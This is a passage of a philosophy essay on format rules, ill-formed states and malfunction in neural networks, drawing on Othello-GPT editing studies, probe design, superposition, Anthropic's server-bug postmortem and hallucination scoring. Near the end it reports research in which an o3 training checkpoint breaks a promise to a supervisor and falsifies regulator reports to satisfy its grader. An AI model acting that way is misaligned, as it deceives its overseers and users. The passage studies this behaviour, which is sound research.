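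Lande's reply is convincing for questions such as whether two features share a representation. It does not help us tell whether a content is inexpressible or has zero probability, because both hypotheses predict the same pattern of what can occur together. In one of Lande's examples, an equilateral triangle can seem to point towards any of its three corners, but when people see several matching triangles as a group, all of them seem to point the same way. Lande suggests that representations of the triangles can combine into a representation of a group only if their directions are parallel. But a visual system that gave zero probability to a group with mixed directions would produce the same experiences.

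Anderson's conclusion stands on this narrower question, but it concerns only behaviour. If researchers could put a system directly into the missing state and see how later processes respond, they would have evidence that behaviour cannot provide.

### A line between building and choosing

The objection is right that format rules can consist entirely of processing. Competition between units can limit each cell to one symbol, and a constraint can gradually become firmer until nothing violates it. If the distinction were only about how firm a constraint is, it would be a matter of degree, with zero probability of violation at one end.

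But the states that a system can build and use also differ from the states that it selects. A programmer could make the chess program report nine pawns just by changing a probability, but to make it report two pieces on one square, the programmer would have to change the grid and every process that reads it. This difference can't be seen in the program's reports, but it affects what the program could learn, what would happen if someone altered the program, and which other tasks the same grid could be used for.

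The line between format and computation is sharper in some systems than in others. It is sharp in a digital circuit, which treats a voltage as 0, 1 or neither. It may be gradual in a brain if the neurons that read a visual array respond in a partly normal way to a mixture of two colour codes. Learning may also blur the line, because changes in connections between neurons could alter both what the visual system expects and which codes it can use.

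The line also depends on what an investigator wants to explain, since the investigator has to decide which later processes matter, as with the "12" that appears partway through binary addition. But once the investigator has chosen a question, such as whether action can use a pair of conflicting slant estimates, the answer depends on the brain.

The two explanations of the Exclusion Law lead to the same predictions about what people see now, but different predictions about what could change it. If the law depends on a very strong expectation, weakening that expectation and providing enough evidence should make a surface look both pure red and pure green. If it depends on format, changing expectations would not be enough without also changing the colour codes or the processes that read them.

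## What could count as a format rule inside a neural network

Researchers can read and change every number in an artificial neural network, so they can put a chosen pair of colour codes into it and see what later stages do with them. Nobody can do this with a person's visual system.

A network holds information as vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Each number is the activation of one unit, so a list of 512 activations corresponds to a point in a 512-dimensional space, called activation space. A feature of the input, such as the colour red, often corresponds to a direction in this space. The further the vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the network represents red. The next layer multiplies the vector by weights learned in training, so only some directions affect its output. The vector is therefore a vehicle, and the directions that affect later layers are candidates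 for its syntactic properties.

None of this assumes that networks have experiences. Green defines format and ill-formedness only in terms of vehicles, computations and contents, and Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo designed their account of format to cover the layers of artificial networks as well as areas of the brain.

### Design, training and measurement

If two features never seem to occur together in a network's activations, the cause may be the network's architecture, what it learned, or the tool researchers used to detect the features.

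The architecture fixes the size of the vector. A list of 512 numbers has at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a network can store more features than that by using directions that are only roughly at right angles. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of five features stored in two numbers, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. The features interfere with each other, but this does little harm if only a few are active at once. The size of the vector therefore limits how many features a network can represent clearly at one time, but it doesn't rule out any particular pair of features.

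The architecture also constrains attention weights. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the network processes each word using information from earlier words, and it assigns each of those a weight. The standard formula, softmax, makes these weights sum to one, so no state of the network can give a weight of 0.7 to one word and 0.6 to another. The weights must sum to one even when no earlier word is relevant. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) describes small models that had to act only when a trigger appeared. At every other position, they put nearly all their attention on the first item in the sequence. Models using a formula without the sum-to-one rule did the task about as well and gave the first item almost no weight. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists several other designs that relax or drop the rule.

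Nothing the network learns can break the sum-to-one rule, but the rule applies to all information alike, so it cannot explain why red in particular should exclude green.

Training could produce a rule that the architecture does not contain. Two networks with the same design would then allow different combinations if they had learned from different data. Such a rule would be the closest equivalent of a format constraint on colour.

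Limits on a model's output are separate from format rules inside the network. Programmers sometimes force a language model to write in a fixed form, such as a list of dates, by giving zero probability to every continuation that would break the form. This restricts what the model can write next but doesn't change the activations used to compute the original probabilities.

### Opposite ends or separate directions

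Whether a network can represent something as both red and green depends on how it encodes the two colours. If it uses a single number, with 1 for red and −1 for green, it can't represent both at once. No number is both 1 and −1, and adding the two codes gives 0, which represents neither colour. This code works like the mercury in a thermometer, and it meets the condition that Green took from Kulvicki's account of maps.

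Suppose red is (1, 0) and green is (0, 1). Their sum, (1, 1), is also a valid vector. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the same kind of sum to represent purple, with red as (1, 0) and blue as (0, 1). How later layers respond to such a vector determines whether it represents a single mixed colour, two pure colours in the same place, or nothing. If the network never represents a surface as both red and green, either it never learned to produce the sum or some later process removes it.

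The same paper describes a code in between, which places three colours at equal angles around a circle. Red is (1, 0), green is about (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is about (−0.5, −0.87), so the sum of red and green is about (0.5, 0.87). A simple way to score a vector for a colour is to multiply each of its coordinates by the matching coordinate of that colour's vector and add the results. Pure red scores 1 for red, while the sum scores about 0.5 for red, 0.5 for green and −1 for blue. A later layer with a threshold of 0.4 would respond to both red and green, while one with a threshold of 0.75 would respond to neither. Whether red and green exclude each other in this code therefore depends on the later layer as well as the vector.

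Which of these codes a network learns seems to depend on which features occur together. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, trained a small network to compress 40 features into 12 numbers and then recover the features. The features were split into two groups of 20, with at most one feature in each group active at a time. After training, features from different groups had directions at right angles, so the network could represent any such pair without interference. Features from the same group had overlapping directions. If several of these were active together, they could partly cancel, and the network's output might be completely different from its input.

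A network could plausibly learn a format rule this way. Two features never occur together in the data, and the network learns a code that works well only if they don't, so it does not need a separate expectation that they won't. The rule is not absolute, because the forbidden combination still has a vector and later layers may recover some of it.

Huang and Hahn also applied their method to GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They tested whether each kind of information, such as the identity of the previous word, lay mostly in its own part of activation space. On a scale where 1 means complete concentration, their method averaged 0.71, against 0.56 for the best alternative. This suggests that a real language model keeps different variables partly separate, but it doesn't show that two values of one variable can never be active together.

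### How a probe can create an exclusion law

To find out what a vector represents, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads a feature from the activations. The probe gives each possible answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose a probe for surface colour gives red a score of 3.0, green 2.9 and blue −1.

If the probe must assign exactly one colour, the standard method is to raise e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divide each result by the sum of the results. Red gets 20.1 / 38.6, or 52 per cent. If the probe treats each colour as a separate yes-or-no question, the probability for each is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), and the probabilities do not have to add up to 100 per cent.

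| Colour | Score | Probe must choose one | Probe judges each separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3.0 | 52% | 95% |
| Green | 2.9 | 47% | 95% |
| Blue | −1 | 1% | 27% |

The activations are the same in both cases. The probe that can output only one colour seems to show uncertainty between red and green, while the other seems to show that the network represents both. An exclusion law found only with the first probe may result from the probe's design rather than from a rule in the network.

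Converting a choose-one probe's scores into a separate probability for each colour does not solve the problem. Subtracting 5 from every score leaves the choose-one probabilities unchanged but lowers the separate ones to 12 per cent for red and 11 per cent for green. Training a probe to choose one colour therefore leaves open whether the activations represent both colours or neither. Researchers could train separate yes-or-no probes instead, but if every surface in their examples has just one colour, those examples don't show how to classify a vector that combines two either.

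### Boards that no game can reach

Researchers have studied these questions most closely in networks that learned the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input listed only the squares where players had moved, with no information about a board or rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, and the best probes were wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time.

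To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed. In one example they describe, the next layer undid the change, but it persisted when they repeated the edit at later layers. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both the legal moves that were missing and the illegal moves that were included.

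They did this for 1,000 boards that could occur in a legal game and 1,000 that could not. After the edits, the network averaged 0.12 errors on the reachable boards and 0.06 on the unreachable ones. Without the edits, it would have averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that a simpler edit was just as effective. They found that the network encodes discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than black or white. Adding one direction to the activations at each layer changed a disc's owner, with an average of 0.10 errors, and adding another direction removed a disc, with 0.02 errors.

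The unreachable boards are like the nine white pawns in the earlier chess example, which the program's grid could record but which had a probability of zero. No legal game produces such a board, so none appeared in the training data. The later layers of Othello-GPT could still use these boards to predict the right moves, which is strong evidence that the boards were well-formed for the network despite having zero probability.

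The edits did not test an exclusion law, however, because every target board had a single state on each square and none had a disc that was both "mine" and "yours".

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found some evidence about how the network encodes these states. Their probe combines a vector for each square with a vector for each state, and it reached 99 per cent accuracy with state vectors of just two dimensions. One dimension separated empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separated the two players' discs.

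If "mine" and "yours" are opposite ends of one axis, no vector can represent a disc as both. But they may appear opposite partly because the probe must assign each square one of three states. Its probabilities depend only on two differences between the three scores, so two dimensions are enough for any single square. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself represents the board in this way.

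*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a probe that read squares from the network's fifth layer with 99.4 per cent accuracy. When the researchers removed the directions it used for a square and trained a new probe, accuracy fell to 33 per cent, which is chance. So that layer seems to contain no second copy of the board that a similar probe could read. There is no comparable evidence from human vision for Green's uniqueness assumption, that one array underlies all visual experience.

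The four central squares hold discs from the start of the game and can never become empty, so the network has never had to represent one as empty. It might have no code for an empty central square, or it might be able to combine its code for the square with the code for "empty" that it uses elsewhere. Lee and colleagues' probe could help test this, because it has separate vectors for squares and states from which to construct an edit for an empty central square. The same squares also show how limits on output differ from limits on inner states. Othello-GPT has no output for a move to a central square, but probes can still read which player's disc is there.

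### When an edit fails

A failed edit is poor evidence that a network cannot represent something, although a successful edit is good evidence that it can. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained networks of the same design on standard Othello and three simpler variants. Probes could read the board in every variant, but each simplification of the rules made edits less effective.

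In one variant, discs never change colour, and any given square always receives a disc of the same colour. If an edit fails to produce a disc of the other colour there, this is more likely because the network never needed to store the colour than because its format rules that disc out. The colour can be predicted from the fact that the square is occupied, and changing the probe's output then changes nothing the network uses.

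Brodjian and colleagues also trained networks to predict one-dimensional views of moving discs. Edits based on probes for the discs' continuous positions failed. But when the researchers trained a separate map from the positions to the network's activations and replaced the activations with the map's output, the network predicted correctly. The first method had therefore failed for reasons unrelated to what the network could represent.

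Other studies suggest that probes may read information a network barely uses in its predictions. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found that the activation changes that most affected a board probe were almost at right angles to those that most affected the predicted move. According to *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), an Othello network further trained to report the board often recovered only "enough of" it to work out the legal moves. Two boards can have the same legal moves, so correct predictions do not always show which board a network represents.

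The rules of a game also differ from rules of format. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained probes to detect illegal moves from Othello-GPT's activations. The probes could distinguish moves onto occupied squares, moves that trapped nothing and moves out of turn. The network can therefore represent a breach of Othello's rules, so those rules don't limit what its format can express.

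Cao and colleagues found that the directions for "legal" and "illegal" were nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.83, where −1 means exactly opposite. This suggests a code in which each state excludes the other, though some of the opposition may come from the probe. A probe that must choose between two labels responds only to the difference between their scores, and training tends to push the two directions apart.

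They also looked for illegal moves without training a probe on labelled examples, using only how far the activations shifted from one move to the next. This measure scored an illegal move above a legal one about 68 per cent of the time, or 75 per cent after they re-expressed the activations in terms of learned features, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On this measure, illegal moves do not put the network into a sharply separate kind of state.

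### Right answers by an unnatural route

Even a successful edit can be misleading, because common ways of editing activations often produce vectors unlike any that the network produces by itself, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*.

Suppose a network's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. An edit that combines the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1). This vector is about 1.41 from the centre, which puts it outside the circle, so it never occurs naturally even though each of its numbers does.

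An edit that moves a vector outside its natural range is harmless if later layers are insensitive to changes in that direction. In other cases, the edit activates what Grant and colleagues call a "hidden pathway". Their example is a tiny network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. It has three units in its middle layer and outputs A if any of them is active. Natural inputs from class A activate either the first unit or the second, and no natural input activates the third.

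Grant and colleagues then took the average difference between the two classes and added it to inputs from class B. The network now answered A, as intended. But for one of these inputs, only the third unit was active, so the network reached this answer in a way it never normally does. In an extended version of the network, the same edit gave the intended answer in some contexts and an entirely different one in others.

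This makes the test of normal later use harder to apply. Correct move predictions for an unreachable Othello board are evidence, but not proof, that later layers processed the board normally. Researchers would also need to check that the predictions depended on the same units as usual and stayed correct across a range of positions.

Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training their edits to stay close to natural activations. In one set of experiments, this cut the distance between edited and natural activations, on a standard measure, from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. The remedy is sensible for studying how a network normally works, but it could remove the state that someone looking for a format rule wants to study, because a combination that never occurs naturally may have to lie outside the natural range.

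Work on the shape of activation space suggests what ill-formed vectors might look like. Suppose a network represents the hours on a clock face as points around a circle. A straight line from 12 to 6 passes through the centre, which represents no hour, whereas the clockwise path around the circle passes through 3. The centre would be like a voltage between the ranges for 0 and 1 in a digital circuit.

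*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Feucht, 2026) compares edits that follow the curve of natural activations with straight-line edits, in language models and a video model, including on tasks with a circular structure. The curved edits produced natural behaviour, while the straight-line edits passed through unoccupied regions and produced unnatural outputs. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model that predicted numbers from distributions with averages between 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 100. Straight-line edits led to predictions that fitted none of these distributions well.

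An unnatural output does not by itself show that a vector was ill-formed, since the network might be responding normally to very unusual content. Well-formedness in these networks may also be a matter of degree. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that a language model's performance gets steadily worse as edits push its activations further from the natural range, which would make some vectors more usable than others.

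### Opposite traits in one vector

Language models offer a closer parallel to the Exclusion Law than Othello does, because they attribute features to particular people and objects. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave the model Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with a trait such as bravery or patience, and examined its activations at the end of each sentence.

At the end of a sentence about the second character, a single vector contained both that character's trait and the previous character's. The model represented the two traits with different sets of directions, which Bogdan and Lindsey call "slots". Its direction for "this character is brave" had little in common with its direction for "the previous character is brave". A vector can therefore contain "brave" and "timid" without contradiction if they are in different slots. Any exclusion rule would have to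 apply within a slot, as Green's condition on colour codes applies within a cell of an array.

Later layers can compare the slots. Bogdan and Lindsey gave the model lists in which no neighbouring characters had opposite traits, then edited the vector for one character so that the previous character seemed to have the opposite trait. This made the model more likely to report a conflict. But when the model had to say whether anyone in a list was tall, editing the same slot had almost no effect, although a probe could read the answer from it. Like the "12" in binary addition, the slot takes part normally in some later processes but not in others.

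With stronger edits, the model instead reported that the second character's own trait was "unknown". Bogdan and Lindsey attribute this to the general confusion that strong edits cause. We might also expect it if incompatible codes cancelled out or if the model could not use a vector that broke a rule. But their edit placed the opposite trait in the slot for the previous character, so it never gave one character two opposite traits.

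Their final experiment shows the risk of treating a model's limits as format rules. They gave various models sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which seem to require two relations at the word "food", and asked who prepared or consumed what. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, and several much larger models often failed. Someone who tested only those models might have concluded that a language model can attach only one relation to a word. But Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually succeeded, so these two models either can attach two relations to one word or have learned to store the information elsewhere.

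### What would show a learned rule

Othello-GPT could provide a direct test. Researchers could add the codes for "mine" and "yours" to the same square, each at its normal strength, and see which moves the network predicts, since some moves are legal only if the disc is mine and others only if it is yours.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The network predicts both kinds of move | The contradictory square is well-formed, although it never occurs naturally |
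| One code disappears in later layers, and the network predicts the moves for the other | The codes compete, so a computational constraint normally keeps them apart |
| The network treats the square as occupied, but by neither player's disc | The codes cancel like opposite ends of one axis, so no vector represents a disc as both |
| The network's predictions break down wherever they depend on that square | The combination may be ill-formed |

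The last result would need controls, since any large edit might disrupt the network. Edits that move the activations equally far from the natural range, but produce an unreachable board with one state per square, should leave the predictions intact. The breakdown should also occur in every later process that normally uses the square. If only one fails, the fault may lie in that process rather than in the combination.

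A similar test is possible in language models. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) tests the idea that a model links an entity to its attribute by giving both the same internal tag. The researchers replace one entity's tag with another's and check whether the model answers with the other entity's attribute. If models work this way, researchers could give two incompatible attributes the same tag and ask the model about the entity that has that tag.

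Further training could help distinguish a rule of format from an expectation. Suppose researchers trained Othello-GPT on a new version of the game in which a few two-coloured discs belong to both players. If an expectation alone had kept "mine" and "yours" apart, the network should adapt quickly and represent these discs by combining the codes it already has. If its format had ruled out the combination, it would have to develop a new code for these discs and new ways for later layers to read it. Researchers could then add the two old codes to one square in the original network to test whether its later layers could already use the combination.

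## What could count as a malfunction in a trained system

Green expects an ill-formed state to show two signs, a malfunction and an inability to take part normally in later processing. We can test for the second by editing a network's activations, but to recognize the first we need to know what functions the network's parts have. Natural selection may determine the function of an eye. A trained network did not evolve this way, but its makers, training process and users can set different standards for the same output.

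### Three bugs in a language model's servers

*A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made Anthropic's language model Claude give worse answers in August and early September 2025.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests to one version of Claude until a routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour.

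The second began on 25 August, when a wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that should rarely appear. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer.

The third affected how the system chose its words. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a separate program then picks one of the more probable ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which should have made mistakes only about improbable ones. But a hidden bug in the compiler, the software that translates code for a particular chip, sometimes made the method leave out the most probable token.

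Suppose the network gives "Paris" a probability of 90 per cent, "Lyon" 6 per cent and "Nice" 4 per cent. If the program drops "Paris" and chooses between the others in proportion to their probabilities, it will pick "Lyon" 60 per cent of the time and "Nice" 40 per cent. Every answer will be wrong, although the network's probabilities were good.

Users noticed the problems first, but their complaints in early August were hard to tell from the usual ones. Anthropic began to investigate only late in the month, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Its own tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Each bug also had different symptoms on different hardware, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The compiler bug could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. Engineers isolated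 it in a short piece of code that gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic's public log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the incident as resolved on 17 September.

The compiler bug caused a malfunction on almost any account of malfunction, because the selection program should keep the most probable token and it did not. We can see this without a theory of what Claude represents, or even knowing which answers were false.

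Yet there is no sign that the bug produced an ill-formed state. "Lyon" and the Thai greeting consist of ordinary tokens, which the network can process and continue from. Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes suggests that later processing handled the wrong tokens normally. Like Buddy Burmester's hallucinated flowers, these tokens were well-formed even though a malfunction produced them.

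### Design, training and use

Engineers could identify these faults because people had written the faulty code and knew its purpose, but nobody wrote the processes inside the network. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), models like Claude learn their own strategies during training, and developers do not understand how the models do most of what they do.

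A trained system's function could come from what its makers intended, such as for an assistant to answer honestly. It could also come from what training rewarded. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a "loss", a number that measures how badly the network performs on its learning objective (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Internal processes that help reduce the loss tend to survive. A third possible source is what people rely on the model for, which may be something its makers didn't intend and its training didn't reward.

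Whether an output counts as a malfunction can depend on which of these sources is used. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn.

| Standard | Verdict on "3 July" |
|---|---|
| The makers want honest answers | Failure, because the model should have declined |
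| Early training rewards a close match to the patterns of human text | Possibly a success, since a date is a natural reply to the question |
| A test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise | No point, but guessing was still the best policy |
| A user wants to send Kalai a birthday card | Failure |
| A novelist wants a believable date for a character | Success |

Some research on false answers judges them by the model's training documents rather than by the truth. *Innovation* (2026) describes a mathematical framework in which a "fact" is any statement in the range of documents the model learns from. For a model that learns from Wikipedia, hallucinating means producing statements that Wikipedia does not contain. A true statement missing from Wikipedia would therefore count as a hallucination, while a false statement copied from it would not.

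### What the internal states are about

Whether a model's internal states misrepresent anything also depends on their functions. According to teleosemantic theories, a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. These theories usually derive the function from a history of selection or learning.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply this approach to language models. A model's immediate function is to predict the next token, which concerns only language. But companies then train models further on human preferences, which often include factual accuracy. This training favours internal states that help produce accurate answers because they carry information about the world. Such states acquire the function of tracking the world, even in a model that sometimes hallucinates. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that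 learning to predict text can have the same effect in narrow domains. Their example is Othello-GPT, whose internal encoding of the board helped it predict legal moves.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation, including teleosemantic ones. But Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, argues that teleosemantics owes its credibility to cases of animals selected for activities such as feeding and fleeing, and explains much less about systems selected for producing adequate language. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* grants that a model's states represent something, but holds that they at first represent how often words occur together, and that further training redirects them towards human beliefs.

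Suppose a model answers that people use only ten per cent of their brains, a popular misconception. The relevant state is inaccurate only if it represents facts about brains. It may be accurate if it instead represents which words go together or what people believe.

The objection about human beliefs has some force, because people who rate answers can reward only what seems true to them. But schoolteachers are in the same position, and their pupils still learn about history, not just the teacher's opinions. The objection is weaker still for robots. In a later post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to models that learn from images and movements together, where training favours some states because they help the robot achieve a certain result in the world.

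*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes to ignore training history. On this account, a system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it for some purpose, and each component has the function of doing whatever it contributes to that purpose, even if nobody knows what that is. For example, Roman builders used concrete that resisted seawater because minerals in it formed tiny plate-like structures. The builders could not have known about these structures, but the minerals still had the function of forming them. The account also suits researchers who study networks' internal workings, since they usually want to explain how a component contributes to what people now use the model for.

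Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to match a trained model's weights exactly. They hold that its states would have no functions, so there would be no objective basis for calling any of its outputs correct or incorrect. On the deployment account, however, the network would acquire functions as soon as someone started using it. The deployment account is more useful for diagnosing errors, because an engineer repairing the untrained network would look for the same faults as in the trained model.

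However, a system can have as many deployment functions as people have purposes for it. If a swindler tries to use a company's chatbot to write fraudulent letters, a component that makes it refuse serves the company's purpose and obstructs the swindler's. We can say whether the refusal is a malfunction only after choosing which of these purposes to judge it by.

Both accounts also apply "malfunction" very broadly. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that neurons with the function of detecting edges malfunction whenever they respond and no edge is present. On that view, even an ideal observer's illusions would involve malfunctions. It is more useful for diagnosis to define the function relative to the available evidence, for example as "detect edges as reliably as the light allows". A process can then work properly and still be wrong some of the time.

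### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that confident false answers need no such fault. Their explanation has two parts, which correspond to two stages of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to match the patterns in a huge amount of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has seen too little about a person cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after this stage. More generally, they prove that a model's rate of false outputs is, roughly, at least twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid.

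A program could avoid such errors entirely by answering a fixed list of questions and replying "I don't know" to everything else, but it would be very bad at matching the patterns of ordinary text. So the errors are a side effect of doing well at what this stage rewards.

The second part concerns tests. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If p is the probability that the model's best guess is right, then:

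expected score for guessing = (p × 1) + ((1 − p) × 0) = p

expected score for "I don't know" = 0

Guessing is better whenever p, the chance of being right, is above zero. A randomly guessed birthday, with p = 1/365, earns about 0.003 points on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth could give partial credit.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for guessing becomes:

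p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. A threshold of 50 per cent gives a penalty of 1, and one of 75 per cent gives a penalty of 3, although the paper prints 2.

For example, suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 questions out of 100, and their guesses on the other 40 each have a 25 per cent chance of being right. One model leaves those 40 blank, while the other guesses and on average gets 10 right and 30 wrong.

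| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the model that declines | Average score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | −20 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model that guesses is functioning optimally, given the goal of a high score. The fault is in the goal, so engineers would find no broken part in the network.

Other false answers have a different source. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. Kalai and colleagues point out that language models take in words as tokens, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, so most of the letters are not separate parts of the input. The related model DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems in writing before it answers, counted correctly by first spelling the word out. That model could therefore represent the letters separately, so the difficulty was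 in converting tokens into letters rather than a limit of format.

### A signal for familiar names

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces some false answers to the mechanism that controls whether Claude declines a question. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, researchers found that Claude declined unfamiliar questions by default, but that "known entity" circuits could override this default, sometimes wrongly. In one of the paper's examples, the model credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he did not write. The researchers suggest that his name was familiar enough to override the default, although the model did not have the answer.

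This is compatible with the explanation from scoring. Kalai and colleagues explain why training might produce a model that answers when it is unsure, and the Anthropic paper describes the process inside the model that leads to the answer. If guessing earns points, training could make it easier for a familiar name to override the default.

But some part of Claude's training other than scoring must also have encouraged it to decline by default. On a test with no penalty for wrong answers, declining never scores higher than guessing, so a model trained only on such tests should not learn to do this.

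The two accounts also suggest different verdicts on the false answer. Calling it a misfire implies that the signal should be active only when the model can answer correctly. Suppose the model can answer correctly 80 per cent of the time when the signal is active, and has no better evidence. With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer, because 80 per cent is above the threshold of 75. One answer in five will still be false, just as an ideal observer will sometimes misjudge the speed of faint stripes. With a penalty of 9, the threshold is 90 per cent and the model should decline. The signal is equally reliable in both cases, so the false answers are not by themselves evidence of a malfunction. They would be evidence of one if a bug had made the signal active for every name.

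Researchers could compare the two explanations by training copies of one model with different penalties. If the model can detect when it is guessing, a higher penalty should mainly remove false answers. If it can detect only that a name is familiar, a higher penalty should also make it decline many questions it could have answered correctly.

### Pleasing the grader

Training can favour fairly innocent behaviour, such as guessing at birthdays to earn points, but it can also favour behaviour that developers plainly do not want. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever scored well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

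As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike. Højmark and colleagues compare this to a program that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays but had learned to recognize which hospital took them. Its answers could be correct even though it was not doing what its designers wanted. Philosophers discuss a similar problem about frogs. If almost every small dark thing that moved past a frog's ancestors was a fly, it is hard to tell from their history whether selection favoured detecting flies or small dark things.

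To tell the two possibilities apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model had learned about its grader. They trained two copies on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. In the honesty experiment, one copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The documents had to cover both parties' preferences because, in earlier trials, models that learned about only one party tended to infer that the others agreed with it.

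The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. The researchers tested two stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
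|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap was also much larger at the late stage in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

Better absorption of the documents is an unlikely explanation for the later model's behavior. Højmark and colleagues tested this by teaching models each party's arbitrary style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences as training went on. When the documents instead gave conflicting preferences to two other parties, such as users and the company's leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

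The measurement is imperfect, however. When the researchers tried it on models they had trained to favour one party, it usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users seemed to slightly favour the grader in three of four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues think the training had not worked well on this model. The growth of the gap during o3's training is therefore better evidence than the size of any single gap.

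A model that breaks its promise in order to please the grader has failed by the developers' standard, but it may have succeeded by the standard of training, since following the grader is a reliable way to score well. Nothing in the results suggests a broken process or an ill-formed state. In one transcript, the late model uses its information about the grader in an orderly way. It recalls what both parties want, works out that an honest refusal would fail the grader's tests, and breaks its promise.

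The distinction affects the remedy. Anthropic could repair its servers by restoring how they worked before. A reward-seeking model may have no earlier healthy state to restore, and more training may not help because, as Højmark and colleagues note, a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences will score well whether or not it shares the developers' aims.

### Adversarial examples

An older debate about malfunction in networks concerned adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. A slightly altered photograph of a dog, for instance, might still look like a dog to people while a network classifies it as a cat. Many researchers regarded this as a defect. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures in this way, labelled them with the network's wrong answers, and trained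 a new network on them. The new network could classify many ordinary pictures correctly, so it must have learned from patterns that people overlook but that help predict the right label.

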